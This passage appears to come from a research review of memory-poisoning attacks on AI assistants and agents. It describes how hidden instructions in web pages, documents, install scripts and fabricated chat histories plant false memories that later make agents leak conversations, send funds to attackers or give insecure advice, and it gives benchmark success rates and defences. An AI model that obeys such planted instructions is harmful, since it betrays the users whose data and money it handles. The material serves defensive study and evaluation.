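A planted memory can also make an assistant leak information. Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with ChatGPT's macOS app in a 2024 Embrace the Red post, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When a user asked ChatGPT to read a web page, hidden instructions on the page caused it to save a malicious memory. In later conversations, that memory made ChatGPT load an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's messages included in the image's address, so the server could record them.

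ChatGPT added the planted memory to every new conversation, so the attack did not depend on a search to retrieve it. ChatGPT would continue to send out messages even after the user closed the page and started a new chat.

A year later, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks achieved a similar result through compaction. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published by the company's Unit 42 team in October 2025, describes a travel assistant they built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developing agents. At the end of each session, Bedrock uses a model to summarise the conversation and adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these memories for up to 365 days.

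The attack began when the user asked the assistant to read a web page about national parks. Hidden text on the page imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the developer's instructions, so the summarising model treated part of the page as instructions and copied the attacker's commands into the summary. Bedrock's default prompt also included an instruction never to forget any detail, which may have made this more likely.

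Nothing looked wrong during that session because the hidden text targeted the summary rather than the assistant's reply. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and silently sent its details to the attacker's server. Unit 42 had given each user a separate memory, so only the person who submitted the page was affected.

Unit 42 demonstrated the attack using Bedrock's default prompts, with the optional Guardrails protection switched off. The attack can work in that configuration, but Unit 42 did not report how often it would succeed.

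### Waiting for the user to reply

An assistant can refuse to save memories while it reads untrusted material, but an attacker may be able to delay the request until later. Gemini generally avoided using sensitive tools while processing such material, and this restriction appeared to cover its memory tool. In February 2025, Rehberger described a way around the restriction in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on Embrace the Red.

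He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions. They made Gemini end its summary with a question for the user and an instruction to save certain details if the user gave a common reply, such as "yes". When the user answered, Gemini treated the instruction as the user's own request and saved the false information that the user was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat.

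The attack left visible signs. Gemini's summary included the condition, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information when it used the memory tool. Rehberger expects hidden instructions to become harder to spot as context windows and responses grow longer, though his demonstration did not test this.

In the MPBench tests, a similar delayed command worked far more often on Hermes than on OpenClaw, so a successful demonstration on one assistant is weak evidence of how often the method would work on another.

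### Memory files that other programs can change

An attacker can sometimes plant a memory without persuading the model to save it. In 2026, Cisco disclosed MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code keeps notes about a user's preferences and projects in files on the user's computer, and other programs running under the same account can change those files.

In Cisco's test, a user asked Claude Code to set up a downloaded project. The agent offered to install the software packages the project needed, and the user agreed. During installation, a malicious script overwrote the memory files for every project on the computer. It also changed a setting to add the attacker's text to every prompt, and made automatic memory turn back on if the user had disabled it.

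The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of each relevant memory file into the system prompt, which gave the attacker's text more authority than project notes need. When the researchers asked where to store a secret access key, the poisoned agent recommended putting it in the project's source code, without a security warning.

The script already had access to the user's account before it changed the memory, so an attacker could have used that access to steal files or install other malware. Changing the memory added a lasting influence over the agent's advice, which could look like the user's own preferences.

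Cisco researcher Idan Habler said in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that one poisoned memory could spread between users and to subagents, which are agents that carry out parts of a task for another agent. The test Cisco described shows the poison persisting across sessions and projects on one computer, but does not show it reaching another user.

### When users share a memory

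A memory planted by one user can affect others if their agent keeps a shared history. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS stored conversations from different users and platforms in one database, and its plugins drew on this shared history.

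The researchers first tried an ordinary prompt injection. They replied to an ElizaOS bot on the social network X and asked it to transfer a small amount of cryptocurrency. The bot complied, first with test currency and then with real money. Marking outside text as data and telling the model not to obey it stopped this attack.

The same defence did not stop an attack through memory. On the chat platform Discord, the attacker sent the bot a fabricated history followed by a question about flowers. The bot answered only the question but stored the whole message. When a user on X later requested a transfer, the bot retrieved the false history and sent the funds, which were test currency, to the attacker's address.

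Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark of simulated cryptocurrency tasks, to measure how often false memories influence agents. They ran the main tests, which had 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks, on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Prompt injections almost never succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced model, but attacks through false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time.

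That figure covers only the last stage of memory poisoning, because the benchmark put the false memories directly into the model's input. The prompt injections used a conspicuous, personalised appeal that had worked well in earlier tests, whereas the false memories had a neutral label, so the difference in success may partly reflect how suspicious the text looked.

System prompts that urged caution or required confirmation worked much better against prompt injections than against false memories. Training the model was more effective than these prompts. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on blockchain requests, some with false memories added, and tested it on 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, while performance on harmless tasks improved slightly. These results may not extend to longer tasks or to attacks that differ from the training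 examples.

Overly broad permissions can also expose memories that agents are supposed to keep separate. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported this problem in the starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building and running agents. The toolkit created an access role that let any agent read and poison the memory of every other agent in the account. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded that these roles "should never be used in a production system", according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*.

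### What the vendors changed

The responses to the four demonstrations on commercial products differed, partly because the vendors disagreed with researchers about what counted as a vulnerability.

| Product | Vendor's response | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked the image route in the macOS app in September 2024 | Untrusted pages could still cause ChatGPT to save memories |
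| Gemini | Google rated the likelihood and impact as low, but left open the possibility of a fix | Rehberger's post reported no fix for delayed memory writes |
| Bedrock Agents | Amazon recommended its Guardrails and a prompt that screens input | Developers had to enable the protections |
| Claude Code | Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 | Programs running as the user could still change memory files |

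OpenAI's fix stopped planted memories from leaking conversations but did not prevent outsiders from planting them. When Rehberger reported false memories in May 2024, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. It fixed the leak after he showed that the memories could leak conversations through images. OpenAI had known about this route since April 2023 and had blocked it in the web version that December, but the protection did not cover the macOS app.

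Radware's later *ZombieAgent* demonstration showed the limits of this approach. Instructions in a shared file entered ChatGPT's memory and made it leak data before answering each of the user's questions. The researchers again found ways to send information out, including through images.

Google had taken a similar approach to an earlier attack on Gemini. According to Techzine, Google restricted the links that could carry data out but did not address the delayed use of tools that made the attack possible. Such restrictions prevent one kind of data theft, but an attacker who only wants to change a recommendation doesn't need to send any data out.

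Anthropic's change reduced the authority of stored text. Anthropic considered the user's account on the computer fully trusted and held users responsible for checking the software they install. This boundary is reasonable for a program the user knowingly runs, but it helps little when the agent itself suggests installing a malicious package during a routine task.

Unit 42 attributed the results of its demonstration to the wider, unsolved problem of prompt injection. It agreed with Amazon that the demonstration did not reveal a vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Patlan and colleagues recommended that ElizaOS check the integrity of stored context so that only verified information could influence sensitive actions such as payments.

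### Classification and prevalence

Security organisations now recognise memory poisoning as a separate threat. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), an open-source security community, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, based on input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. The sixth entry, ASI06, covers "Memory & Context Poisoning". A Cisco researcher who co-leads that entry uses MemoryTrap as an example in the project's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

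MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies memory poisoning (AML.T0080.000) as a form of AI agent context poisoning. Microsoft places this technique under "persistence", meaning that it helps an attacker keep influence over time, and separately classifies the links' hidden requests as prompt injection (AML.T0051).

These classifications do not show how often attacks occur. Among the cases described here, only Microsoft's review found attempts to plant memories by people other than researchers. The companies it identified were promoting themselves rather than stealing data or money.

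Some press coverage relies on hypothetical scenarios. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an assistant that stores a false claim from a web page and, a month later, directs a stranded traveller to the wrong company. The scenario comes from a threat model by the security company Forcepoint.

Several of the companies warning about memory poisoning sell products that they say reduce the risk, which is a reason to be cautious about broad claims that it is widespread. Their commercial interest does not invalidate the demonstrations, some of which led vendors to change their products.

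Many successful attacks could go unreported, because a user who receives a biased recommendation weeks after clicking a button has little reason to connect the two. Measuring how often attacks succeed would require evidence from users' saved memories and later conversations, which a review of links in email cannot provide.

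## What a fuller memory store does to a poisoned entry

As a memory store grows, a poisoned entry competes with more entries for retrieval, but outsiders also get more chances to plant another one. Several experiments have measured how a fuller store weakens existing poison, but researchers have hardly begun to measure the two effects together.

### Planting entries through ordinary queries

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on agents whose users share a memory store. The attacker is another user who can only send queries and read the replies. The attack aims to make the agent confuse two things. In the medical example, the agent looks up patient B when someone asks about patient A.

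These agents save each query with the reasoning that answered it and imitate similar records later. The attacker's queries lead the agent to reason that patient A's data is now filed under B, and the agent stores this reasoning as its own work. The attacker then repeats this with less and less prompting. The last records contain an ordinary-looking question and false reasoning, so a normal question about patient A is likely to retrieve them.

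Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack queries and for 76.8% of later questions about the victim. The second figure counts every test question, whether or not the poison had been stored, so it measures the success of the whole attack, including the storage step. That figure ranged from 57% on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to 99% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

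They then varied the number of harmless queries while keeping the number of attack queries the same. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three pairs of victim and target.

| Harmless queries | MIMIC-III records | eICU records | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 96% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 88% | 98% |
| 75 | 44% | 82% | 97% |
| 100 | 31% | 89% | 98% |

Extra entries more than halved the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III but made little difference elsewhere. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similarly worded for every patient, so a harmless record about someone else can look as relevant as the poisoned one. This fits the ranking rule for document collections, where only entries close to the question can displace a poisoned one. Some of the protection on MIMIC-III came before retrieval, because the share of attack queries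 that produced the false reasoning fell from 100% to 82%.

Poisoned entries can also interfere with each other. When an earlier attack had already planted records about a different pair, a new attack's success rate fell from 50% to 30% on MIMIC-III and from 87% to 70% on eICU. Each figure comes from a single pair.

### The retest with existing memories

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* retested MINJA on a health-records agent that already had some legitimate memories. The attack tests used GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and only the defence tests used Gemini-2.0-Flash. Dong and colleagues obtained MINJA's original success rates with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though TechRadar attributes them to the three models used in the retest.

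The retest began with an empty store, two attack queries and a retrieval budget of three. It then added six legitimate memories, two of them about the victim. The table shows how often the agent used the wrong patient's data.

| Existing memories | Attack queries | Retrieval budget | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
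| Six | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six good memories nearly stopped the attack. Doubling the number of attack queries did not restore its success, but a larger retrieval budget did. With six good memories and four attack records, a budget of ten could return the entire store, and with GPT-4o-mini the poison then reached the context every time. The attack still succeeded less often than with an empty store, so the good memories seem to have both kept the poison out of the results and weakened its effect when it did reach the context window.

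The two models may have resisted at different stages. At the smaller budgets, the poison usually failed to reach GPT-4o-mini's context. The paper attributes Llama's resistance to the agent following the correct examples it retrieved, even though it had accepted the poison into memory. This comparison is uncertain because the paper uses "injection success" for both stages.

According to the paper, a hospital system with millions of records would probably be much harder to attack, but its experiment is too small to support that. The experiment tested one question about one pair of patients, and the agent ranked memories by edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one text into another. Millions of records would protect a patient only if enough of them resembled the questions people ask about that patient.

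### One poisoned tool result, followed across sessions

*MemoryDojo* tested larger memory stores and more realistic tasks. In each run, an agent completes a series of tasks, such as paying a bill or arranging a trip, with a new context window for each one. The attacker's only action is to add one instruction to one tool result, normally in the first task. After each task, the memory system stores what happened, and before the next one it retrieves whatever appears relevant.

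The benchmark compares five memory systems. A-MEM stores linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of facts, and Mem0 extracts separate facts. Memora links extracted facts to the sessions they came from. Letta keeps a searchable archive and a small core memory that is always in the context. The main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna both as the agent and for the memory systems' processing.

| Measure | What it records |
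|---|---|
| Insertion | The share of runs in which some form of the poison is in the store after the session that delivered it |
| Retrieval | The share of later sessions in which the system retrieves some form of the poison |
| Persistence | The retrieved poison is in an entry written or changed during the original session |
| Propagation | The retrieved poison is in an entry written or changed afterwards |
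| Task-level reach | The share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted |
| Run-level reach | The share of runs in which this happens in at least one later task |

A poisoned instruction can spread when an agent retrieves it, obeys it, and then stores an account of the session. The store then holds a second poisoned entry, even though the attacker has sent nothing new. In runs that stayed within one kind of work, such as banking, 18% to 40% of poisoned retrievals included an entry the agent had stored this way, depending on the memory system. When an automated process had improved the wording of the attack, the range was 37% to 63%. A growing store can therefore gain more poisoned entries as well as more entries that compete with them.

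Even when the system retrieved the poison, the agent often ignored it. With the original wording, the agent carried out the attack in only 14% to 24% of those sessions. *MemSecBench* (2026) also found that the largest drop came between recalling the poison and acting on it. Across 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model, 84% of attacks were written to memory and 76% were later recalled, but only 54% influenced the agent's decision and 50% produced the intended consequence.

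### After fifty sessions of harmless history

*MemoryDojo* tested a fuller store using 31 series of tasks that mixed four kinds of work. It ran each series with four attacks, once starting from an empty memory and once after loading a history of harmless conversations. The histories averaged 48 sessions and about 500 messages. Each cell gives the figure for the empty memory first, then the figure for the memory with the history loaded.

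| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Task-level reach | Run-level reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 96.77% → 97.58% | 69.99% → 37.98% | 8.24% → 4.66% | 46.77% → 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 96.77% → 100% | 13.17% → 5.32% | 2.73% → 1.54% | 25.00% → 12.90% |
| Letta | 96.77% → 95.97% | 55.66% → 7.94% | 14.29% → 0% | 37.90% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 49.19% → 47.58% | 38.02% → 19.38% | 6.43% → 2.58% | 32.26% → 21.77% |
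| Memora | 97.58% → 96.77% | 74.42% → 44.18% | 8.44% → 5.32% | 60.48% → 45.16% |

The history barely changed how often the five systems stored the poison, but all five retrieved it less often, and its task-level reach fell in each. In A-MEM, Graphiti and Memora, the drop in retrieval accounts for the whole drop in reach. When these three systems did retrieve the poison, the agent was at least as likely to act on it as without the history.

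The poisoned entries often had little to do with the agent's next request, unlike the false texts in PoisonedRAG, so even harmless conversations about other subjects could displace them from the retrieved results. The runs without history also began with almost nothing in memory. A-MEM writes one note per session and retrieves up to five, so a poisoned note doesn't have to outrank other notes until the store holds more than five. Part of the measured drop may simply come from the store growing past that size.

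Loading the history changed Letta's results the most. Without it, the poison's task-level reach in Letta stayed at around 15% even more than 30 sessions after the attack, while its reach in the other systems declined. This is probably because the poison had entered core memory, which Letta supplies in every session. The paper suggests that existing memories affect what Letta later promotes to core memory. With the history loaded, the poison apparently seldom entered core memory, and the agent never acted on it in a later task.

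Memora shows why the task-level figure can mislead. The poison reached 5.32% of later tasks but 45.16% of runs, because each run had about 21 later tasks on average. These percentages correspond to about 138 affected tasks in 56 of the 124 runs. If every task had carried the same independent risk, about 59% of runs would have had at least one failure, so the failures were somewhat concentrated in particular runs.

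They were also concentrated in particular tasks. Without the history, Memora's task-level reach was 24% on tasks of the kind the attack targeted and 3% on other tasks. A user who often asks for that kind of work faces a much higher risk than average.

In a separate test, the attacker waited until the middle of a run, when the agent had already stored its own work. These runs stayed within one kind of work and used the improved wording. Compared with an attack in the first session, task-level reach fell from 46% to 7% on Letta but rose from 21% to 25% on Mem0, so a fuller store does not always weaken an attack.

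The competition can also harm recall of harmless conversations. After the runs with history, *MemoryDojo* tested each agent with a question about the earlier harmless conversations. Poisoning made A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 less accurate on these questions, while Letta and Memora showed no significant change.

### Dilution against accumulating exposure

All of the *MemoryDojo* runs contain one poisoned tool result, however much harmless material surrounds it. A real assistant that handles mail for a year reads thousands of outside items. If each has an independent chance q of planting a poisoned entry, the chance of at least one after n items is:

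P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 0.1%, the chance of having at least one poisoned entry is 9.5% after 100 items and 63% after 1,000. These figures rest on the strong assumption that items are independent. An attacker may send the same person many similar emails, and a filter that misses one will probably miss the others. Poisoned entries would then be concentrated among fewer users, so any given user would be less likely to have one than the formula suggests.

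Planting an entry is only the first stage. Let r(n) be the chance that the system retrieves a planted entry for a particular request after the agent has read n items, and a the chance that the agent then acts on it. The expected number of poisoned entries that affect the request is:

E = n · q · r(n) · a

Exposure increases n, while dilution reduces r(n). If r(n) falls in proportion to 1/n, the two effects cancel out. For example, 100 items would plant 0.1 entries on average and 1,000 items would plant one. If the chance that a planted entry affects the request falls from 20% to 2%, E is 0.02 in both cases. If it falls only to 10%, E rises fivefold to 0.1. So the risk from a single request can grow even as each poisoned entry becomes less effective.

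Most of the measured declines were slower than this break-even rate. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a tenfold increase in records cut the success of a single harmful entry by less than half. Success fell most for fragments, to about a fifth. With MINJA, quadrupling the number of harmless queries cut success on MIMIC-III to a little under half. These figures would imply a rising risk if outsiders' chances to plant entries grew as fast as the store.

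That conclusion probably overstates the danger, because the experiments tested each attack with requests it was meant to affect. Many planted entries would concern something the user never asks about. Pulipaka and colleagues estimated that attacks meant to change a model's general behaviour succeeded 41% to 74% of the time when the later request was close to the attacker's aim, but at most 1% when it was distant. MINJA's test of an already poisoned store also suggests that ten planted entries may do less than ten times the harm of one. And if most new entries come from the user, the store can grow much faster than the number of poisoned entries in it.

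However, an attacker can prepare for a full store. The method in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* tests poisoned text on local copies of memory systems that already contain harmless entries on the target subject, then revises the text according to whether the copies store it, retrieve it and act on it. But in tests of four earlier attacks, changing the poisoned text to improve retrieval reduced the share of it that the systems stored from 59.4% to 47.3%.

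To measure both effects, a study would have to vary the number of legitimate entries and the number of outside items, separately and together. One group of agents could gain only legitimate entries. A second could read more outside items, some of them poisoned, while the researchers removed old legitimate entries to keep the store the same size. A third could gain legitimate entries and also read more outside items. All the groups would need the same fixed retrieval budget and the same number and mix of later tasks, since run-level reach rises with the number of tasks even if nothing else changes.

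*Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents* (2026) tests store size and the number of poisoned records separately. Its attack, MemPoison, is unrelated to the benchmark of that name by Gao and colleagues. One series of tests increased the number of harmless records from 1,000 to 7,000 with a single poisoned record. Another increased the poisoned records from one to four among 8,000 harmless ones. Because each series changed only one quantity, neither shows whether more poisoned records would make up for a larger store. *MemoryDojo* leaves runs with several poisonings to future work.

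### Errors an agent writes itself

Most of this evidence assumes that the other entries in the store are correct. But an agent can retrieve a mistake, repeat it in an answer and save the answer as a new entry. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this loop with no attacker involved.

Their store began with ten records about an invented company, some of which gave a figure with one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the system picked eight records at random, asked the model for the figure, and added the answer to the store. It never deleted any records. The researchers wrote only the initial errors, and the models produced the rest. The main tests used five open models, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B.

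In 220 runs that began with nine false records out of ten, the store usually ended either mostly true or mostly false. About 79% of the runs ended with a false majority. Only 3.6% ended with between 31% and 51% of their records false, compared with the roughly 21% expected if the results were spread evenly. An average across runs would therefore describe few of them.

Two runs with Gemma diverged at the first step. In both, the model saw seven false records and one true one, but it gave the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. The store ended 6.9% false in the run that began with the true answer and 99.4% false in the other. The runs concerned different invented facts, so chance in the retrieval may not be the only reason they diverged.

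A simple calculation explains how an answer changes the store. Suppose it has n records, a share f of them is false, and the model gives a false answer with probability g. The expected change in the false share after the next answer is:

Expected change in f = (g − f) / (n + 1)

A model's answers tend to lower the share of falsehoods in the store if the model repeats falsehoods less often than they occur there, and to raise it if the model repeats them more often. Four of the five models tended to lower the share at the start, yet many of their runs still ended with a mostly false store. Chen and colleagues could not explain why the first few steps mattered so much.

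More capable models had the same problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly false store. Prior knowledge helped, though a personal assistant has none about Maria's address. In a test on real capital cities where every retrieved record was false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

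### When later records correct the store

Chen and colleagues then replaced some of the models' answers with true records. The table shows how often the store still ended up mostly false. Each figure covers 15 runs. With no replacements, the rate in the same small sample was 47%.

| True records added | At the start | Spread evenly | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
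| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

True records helped most at the start, and 45 of them at the end made no difference. The exact percentages are unreliable, since the rate without corrections was 79% in the larger sample, but the order of the three schedules stayed the same in a test with 220 runs for each.

Dilution explains much of the difference. Adding one true record to a store of ten with nine false ones lowers the false share from 90% to 82%, but adding it to a store of 150 with 135 false ones lowers the share only to 89%. An early correction also changes what the model sees before it writes most of its own records. A new record therefore has less effect in a fuller store, which can make a new falsehood less influential but an old one harder to correct.

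This also limits defences that rely on the majority of records being correct. Chen and colleagues tested a rule that saved an answer only if it agreed with the records already in the store. When most of those records were false at the start, the rule kept out corrections and left about 99% of the records false for every model. The consistency check that Gao and colleagues tested worked because the entries it relied on were correct.

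The agent became unreliable even though the true records were still in the store. In a test on stores where 90% of the records were false, Gemma gave the right answer 19% of the time from a single random selection of records. When it tried eight selections, it answered 63% of the questions correctly at least once.

Random retrieval is the least realistic part of the experiment, and it strongly affects the results. In a smaller test that began with one false record in ten, 53% of stores ended up mostly false with random retrieval, but only 3% did with embedding retrieval. When nine in ten records were false at the start, the figures were 93% with random retrieval and 100% with embedding retrieval. Embedding retrieval kept returning nearly the same records, which pushed the store further in the direction it had started. An agent that begins with mostly correct memories may therefore be safer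 than the random-retrieval results suggest, while one that begins with mostly false memories is less likely to recover.

The results also depend on a store that never removes anything. A system that replaces old entries could delete an error, but it could also delete the last correct record. Chen and colleagues do not say how often such contamination occurs in deployed agents.

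## Limits on what is written, kept and retrieved

Developers can limit what a system writes to memory, what it keeps there, and what it retrieves for a request. True and false entries pass through the same stages, so a limit that excludes poisoned entries usually excludes some useful ones too.

### Matched clean and poisoned tests

Most studies of memory poisoning test a complete system, which makes it hard to tell which stage let the attack through. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (Zang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents MemGauge, a test framework that changes one stage at a time and holds the others fixed.

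Each test case has a question that depends on memory and, by default, a store of 100 entries about other subjects. In the clean condition, the agent has also had a conversation that contains the answer. The poisoned condition adds a second conversation, in which an attacker promotes a particular wrong answer. The model, prompts and settings are the same in both conditions, so any difference in the answers comes from the attacker's conversation.

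Clean utility is the share of correct answers without poison, and poisoned utility is the share of correct answers with it. Attack success is the share of poisoned cases in which the agent gives the attacker's answer. Poisoned utility and attack success may not add up to 100%, because the agent can give a wrong answer that isn't the attacker's.

The main tests used 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 100 questions each from LongMemEval and LoCoMo. Poison arrived either through user queries, as in MINJA, or through tool results, using Pulipaka and colleagues' attack. A language model scored the answers, and its scores matched those of a five-person panel in 91% of the cases the panel checked.

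### How much to write

To limit what is written to memory, MemGauge splits each conversation into small units of information. The agent's own model ranks the units by how useful they seem, and the system stores only the highest-ranked share.

When the system stored less than 30% of the units, attack success stayed near zero, but clean utility reached only about 15–20%. Between 30% and 50%, clean utility rose to roughly 20–42%, while attack success generally stayed below 10%. Above 50%, attack success rose steeply, reaching 37–64% when the system stored everything. Clean utility kept rising, but poisoned utility fell to between 3% and 34%.

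Much of the benefit of a limit near 50% came from ranking the units. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LongMemEval and MINJA, storing half the units gave 43–47% clean utility and 2–8% attack success when a language model ranked them. Storing the first half in chronological order gave 33% clean utility and 27% attack success, and storing a random half gave 16% clean utility.

The ranking probably helped because the models placed the most damaging parts of the poisoned conversation low on the list. Zang and colleagues did not test an attacker who wrote text designed to rank highly. MemGhost's success with optimised emails suggests that such an attacker could do better.

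The 50% figure also does not apply directly to existing products. Mem0 kept information from only 36.5% of the units, yet attacks on it succeeded 32.6% of the time with its memory management switched off. Mem0 selects and rewrites information in its own way, so the share it keeps is not the same as the top share of a ranked list.

### Which entries to keep

In its second set of tests, MemGauge applied four management policies to the same stored entries. Three of the policies quarantine suspect entries, so the entries stay on record but the system cannot retrieve them.

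| Policy | What it quarantines |
|---|---|
| No management | Nothing |
| Provenance quarantine | Entries from sources marked as untrusted |
| Numeric conflict | New entries whose numbers conflict with a trusted entry |
| Strict conflict | Entries inconsistent with a verified outcome, such as a user's confirmation |

Clean utility varied by only 3 to 5 percentage points between policies, while attack success varied by up to 62 points. Provenance quarantine nearly eliminated the attack through tool results but gave limited protection against MINJA, which arrives through the user's side of the conversation. The strict policy reduced both attacks more consistently, but it assumes complete and reliable feedback about what is true, so Zang and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what memory management could achieve.

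They also varied the number of background entries from 50 to 500, again with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LongMemEval and MINJA. Without management, a larger store lowered both attack success and clean utility, since more entries competed for retrieval. Competition also reduced the retrieval of poison in MemoryDojo's tests with long histories. With 500 entries and no management, attacks still succeeded 52% of the time. Provenance quarantine cut that rate to 37% without reducing clean utility. The two conflict policies cut it further, but the numeric policy reduced clean utility by 8 percentage points and the strict one by 6.

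Existing memory systems have built-in methods for merging and updating entries. The table shows the results when Zang and colleagues turned these on, with 100 background entries and a retrieval budget of five.

| System | Clean utility, off → on | Poisoned utility, off → on | Attack success, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 53.3% → 54.1% | 21.3% → 34.3% | 32.6% → 17.6% |
| Hindsight | 56.3% → 52.4% | 16.5% → 24.0% | 47.5% → 29.3% |
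| LangMem | 52.8% → 52.3% | 15.8% → 32.5% | 47.3% → 22.5% |
| A-MEM | 48.3% → 46.0% | 13.0% → 21.8% | 40.3% → 29.7% |

Memory management helped in all four systems and lowered clean utility by at most about 4 percentage points. Even so, utility under attack stayed well below clean utility in every system.

### How much to retrieve

MemGauge sets the probability that a decisive entry is among the five entries retrieved, and this probability is the same for the helpful entry and the poisoned one. When Zang and colleagues raised the probability, clean utility rose from about 10–25% to 43–70% and attack success from about 5–18% to 34–64%.

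Some of this link arises because the experiment gives both entries the same probability. When the helpful entry's probability stayed at 80% and only the poisoned entry's rose, from 20% to 100%, attack success rose from 13% to 63%. A retriever that could distinguish the two entries, for example by using their authority, would therefore avoid much of the risk.

Clean utility and attack success also rose together in the four existing systems, which do their own ranking. When the retrieval budget increased from one entry to seven, clean utility rose from 25–29% to 53–64% and attack success from 5–12% to 36–54%.

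### Choosing a retrieval budget

The Mem0 results show how a developer might choose k. Its management was off in these tests.

| k | Clean utility | Poisoned utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.287 | 0.246 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.245 | 0.249 |
| 5 | 0.533 | 0.213 | 0.326 |
| 7 | 0.586 | 0.194 | 0.361 |

Let p be the share of tasks that face poison, and let c be the cost of a successful attack, measured in correct answers. The average value of a task is then:

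V(k) = (1 − p) · clean utility + p · poisoned utility − p · c · attack success

Suppose that 1% of tasks face poison. Moving from k = 1 to k = 7 is worthwhile when:

0.99 · (0.586 − 0.287) + 0.01 · (0.194 − 0.246) > 0.01 · c · (0.361 − 0.047)

The left side is about 0.2955 and the right side is 0.00314c, so k = 7 is better when c is below about 94. Over 10,000 tasks, the larger budget produces about 2,955 more correct answers and 31 more successful attacks, or about one more attack for every 94 more correct answers.

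In this example, the best of the four budgets is k = 7 if a successful attack is considered less harmful than losing 94 correct answers, and k = 1 if it is considered more harmful. The middle settings are never the best choice. Going from k = 1 to k = 3 brings almost two-thirds of the total increase in attack success but less than half of the gain in clean utility.

The answer depends heavily on how common poison is. The break-even harm rises to about 950 correct answers if poison affects 0.1% of tasks, and falls to about 8 if it affects 10%. Management also changes the choice, since k = 5 with Mem0's management on would beat both k = 1 and k = 7 without it for any harm between about 23 and 196 correct answers.

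The calculation assumes that every correct answer has the same value and that an ordinary wrong answer does no harm, and it ignores the expense of processing more text. It also assumes that "facing poison" means what it does in MemGauge, where the attacker has planted a false answer to that very question. Few users could estimate p on that definition. The harm c is easier to think about, and it varies between tasks. A biased restaurant recommendation may do far less harm than 94 correct answers do good, while a contract sent to an attacker may do far more. An agent could therefore use a large budget for recommendations and a small one before it sends documents or money.

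### Scoring entries before storage

MemGauge's write limit stores a fixed share of each conversation, however much of it is worth keeping. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, propose A-MAC, which scores each candidate entry separately and stores it only if the score reaches a threshold:

S = w₁ · utility + w₂ · confidence + w₃ · novelty + w₄ · recency + w₅ · type

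A-MAC decides whether to store a memory entry by comparing a weighted total of five features with a threshold. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. A language model estimates the entry's future utility. Confidence measures how closely the entry's wording matches something in the conversation, and novelty measures how much it differs from existing entries. The recency score halves about every 69 hours. The type score is higher for lasting information, such as a preference, than for a passing mood. A-MAC learns the weights and the threshold from conversations labelled to show which entries are worth storing.

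On LoCoMo, A-MAC stored 97.2% of the useful entries, and 41.7% of what it stored was useful. A-MEM stored every useful entry, but only 37.1% of its entries were useful. Removing the type score hurt A-MAC's performance most.

A separate test shows what a stricter threshold loses. Its percentages correspond to 36 useful entries in every 100 candidates.

| Threshold | Candidates stored, out of 100 | Useful entries stored, out of 36 |
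|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 93 | 35 |
| 0.55 | 83 | 34 |
| 0.60 | 76 | 30 |
| 0.65 | 57 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 42 | 16 |

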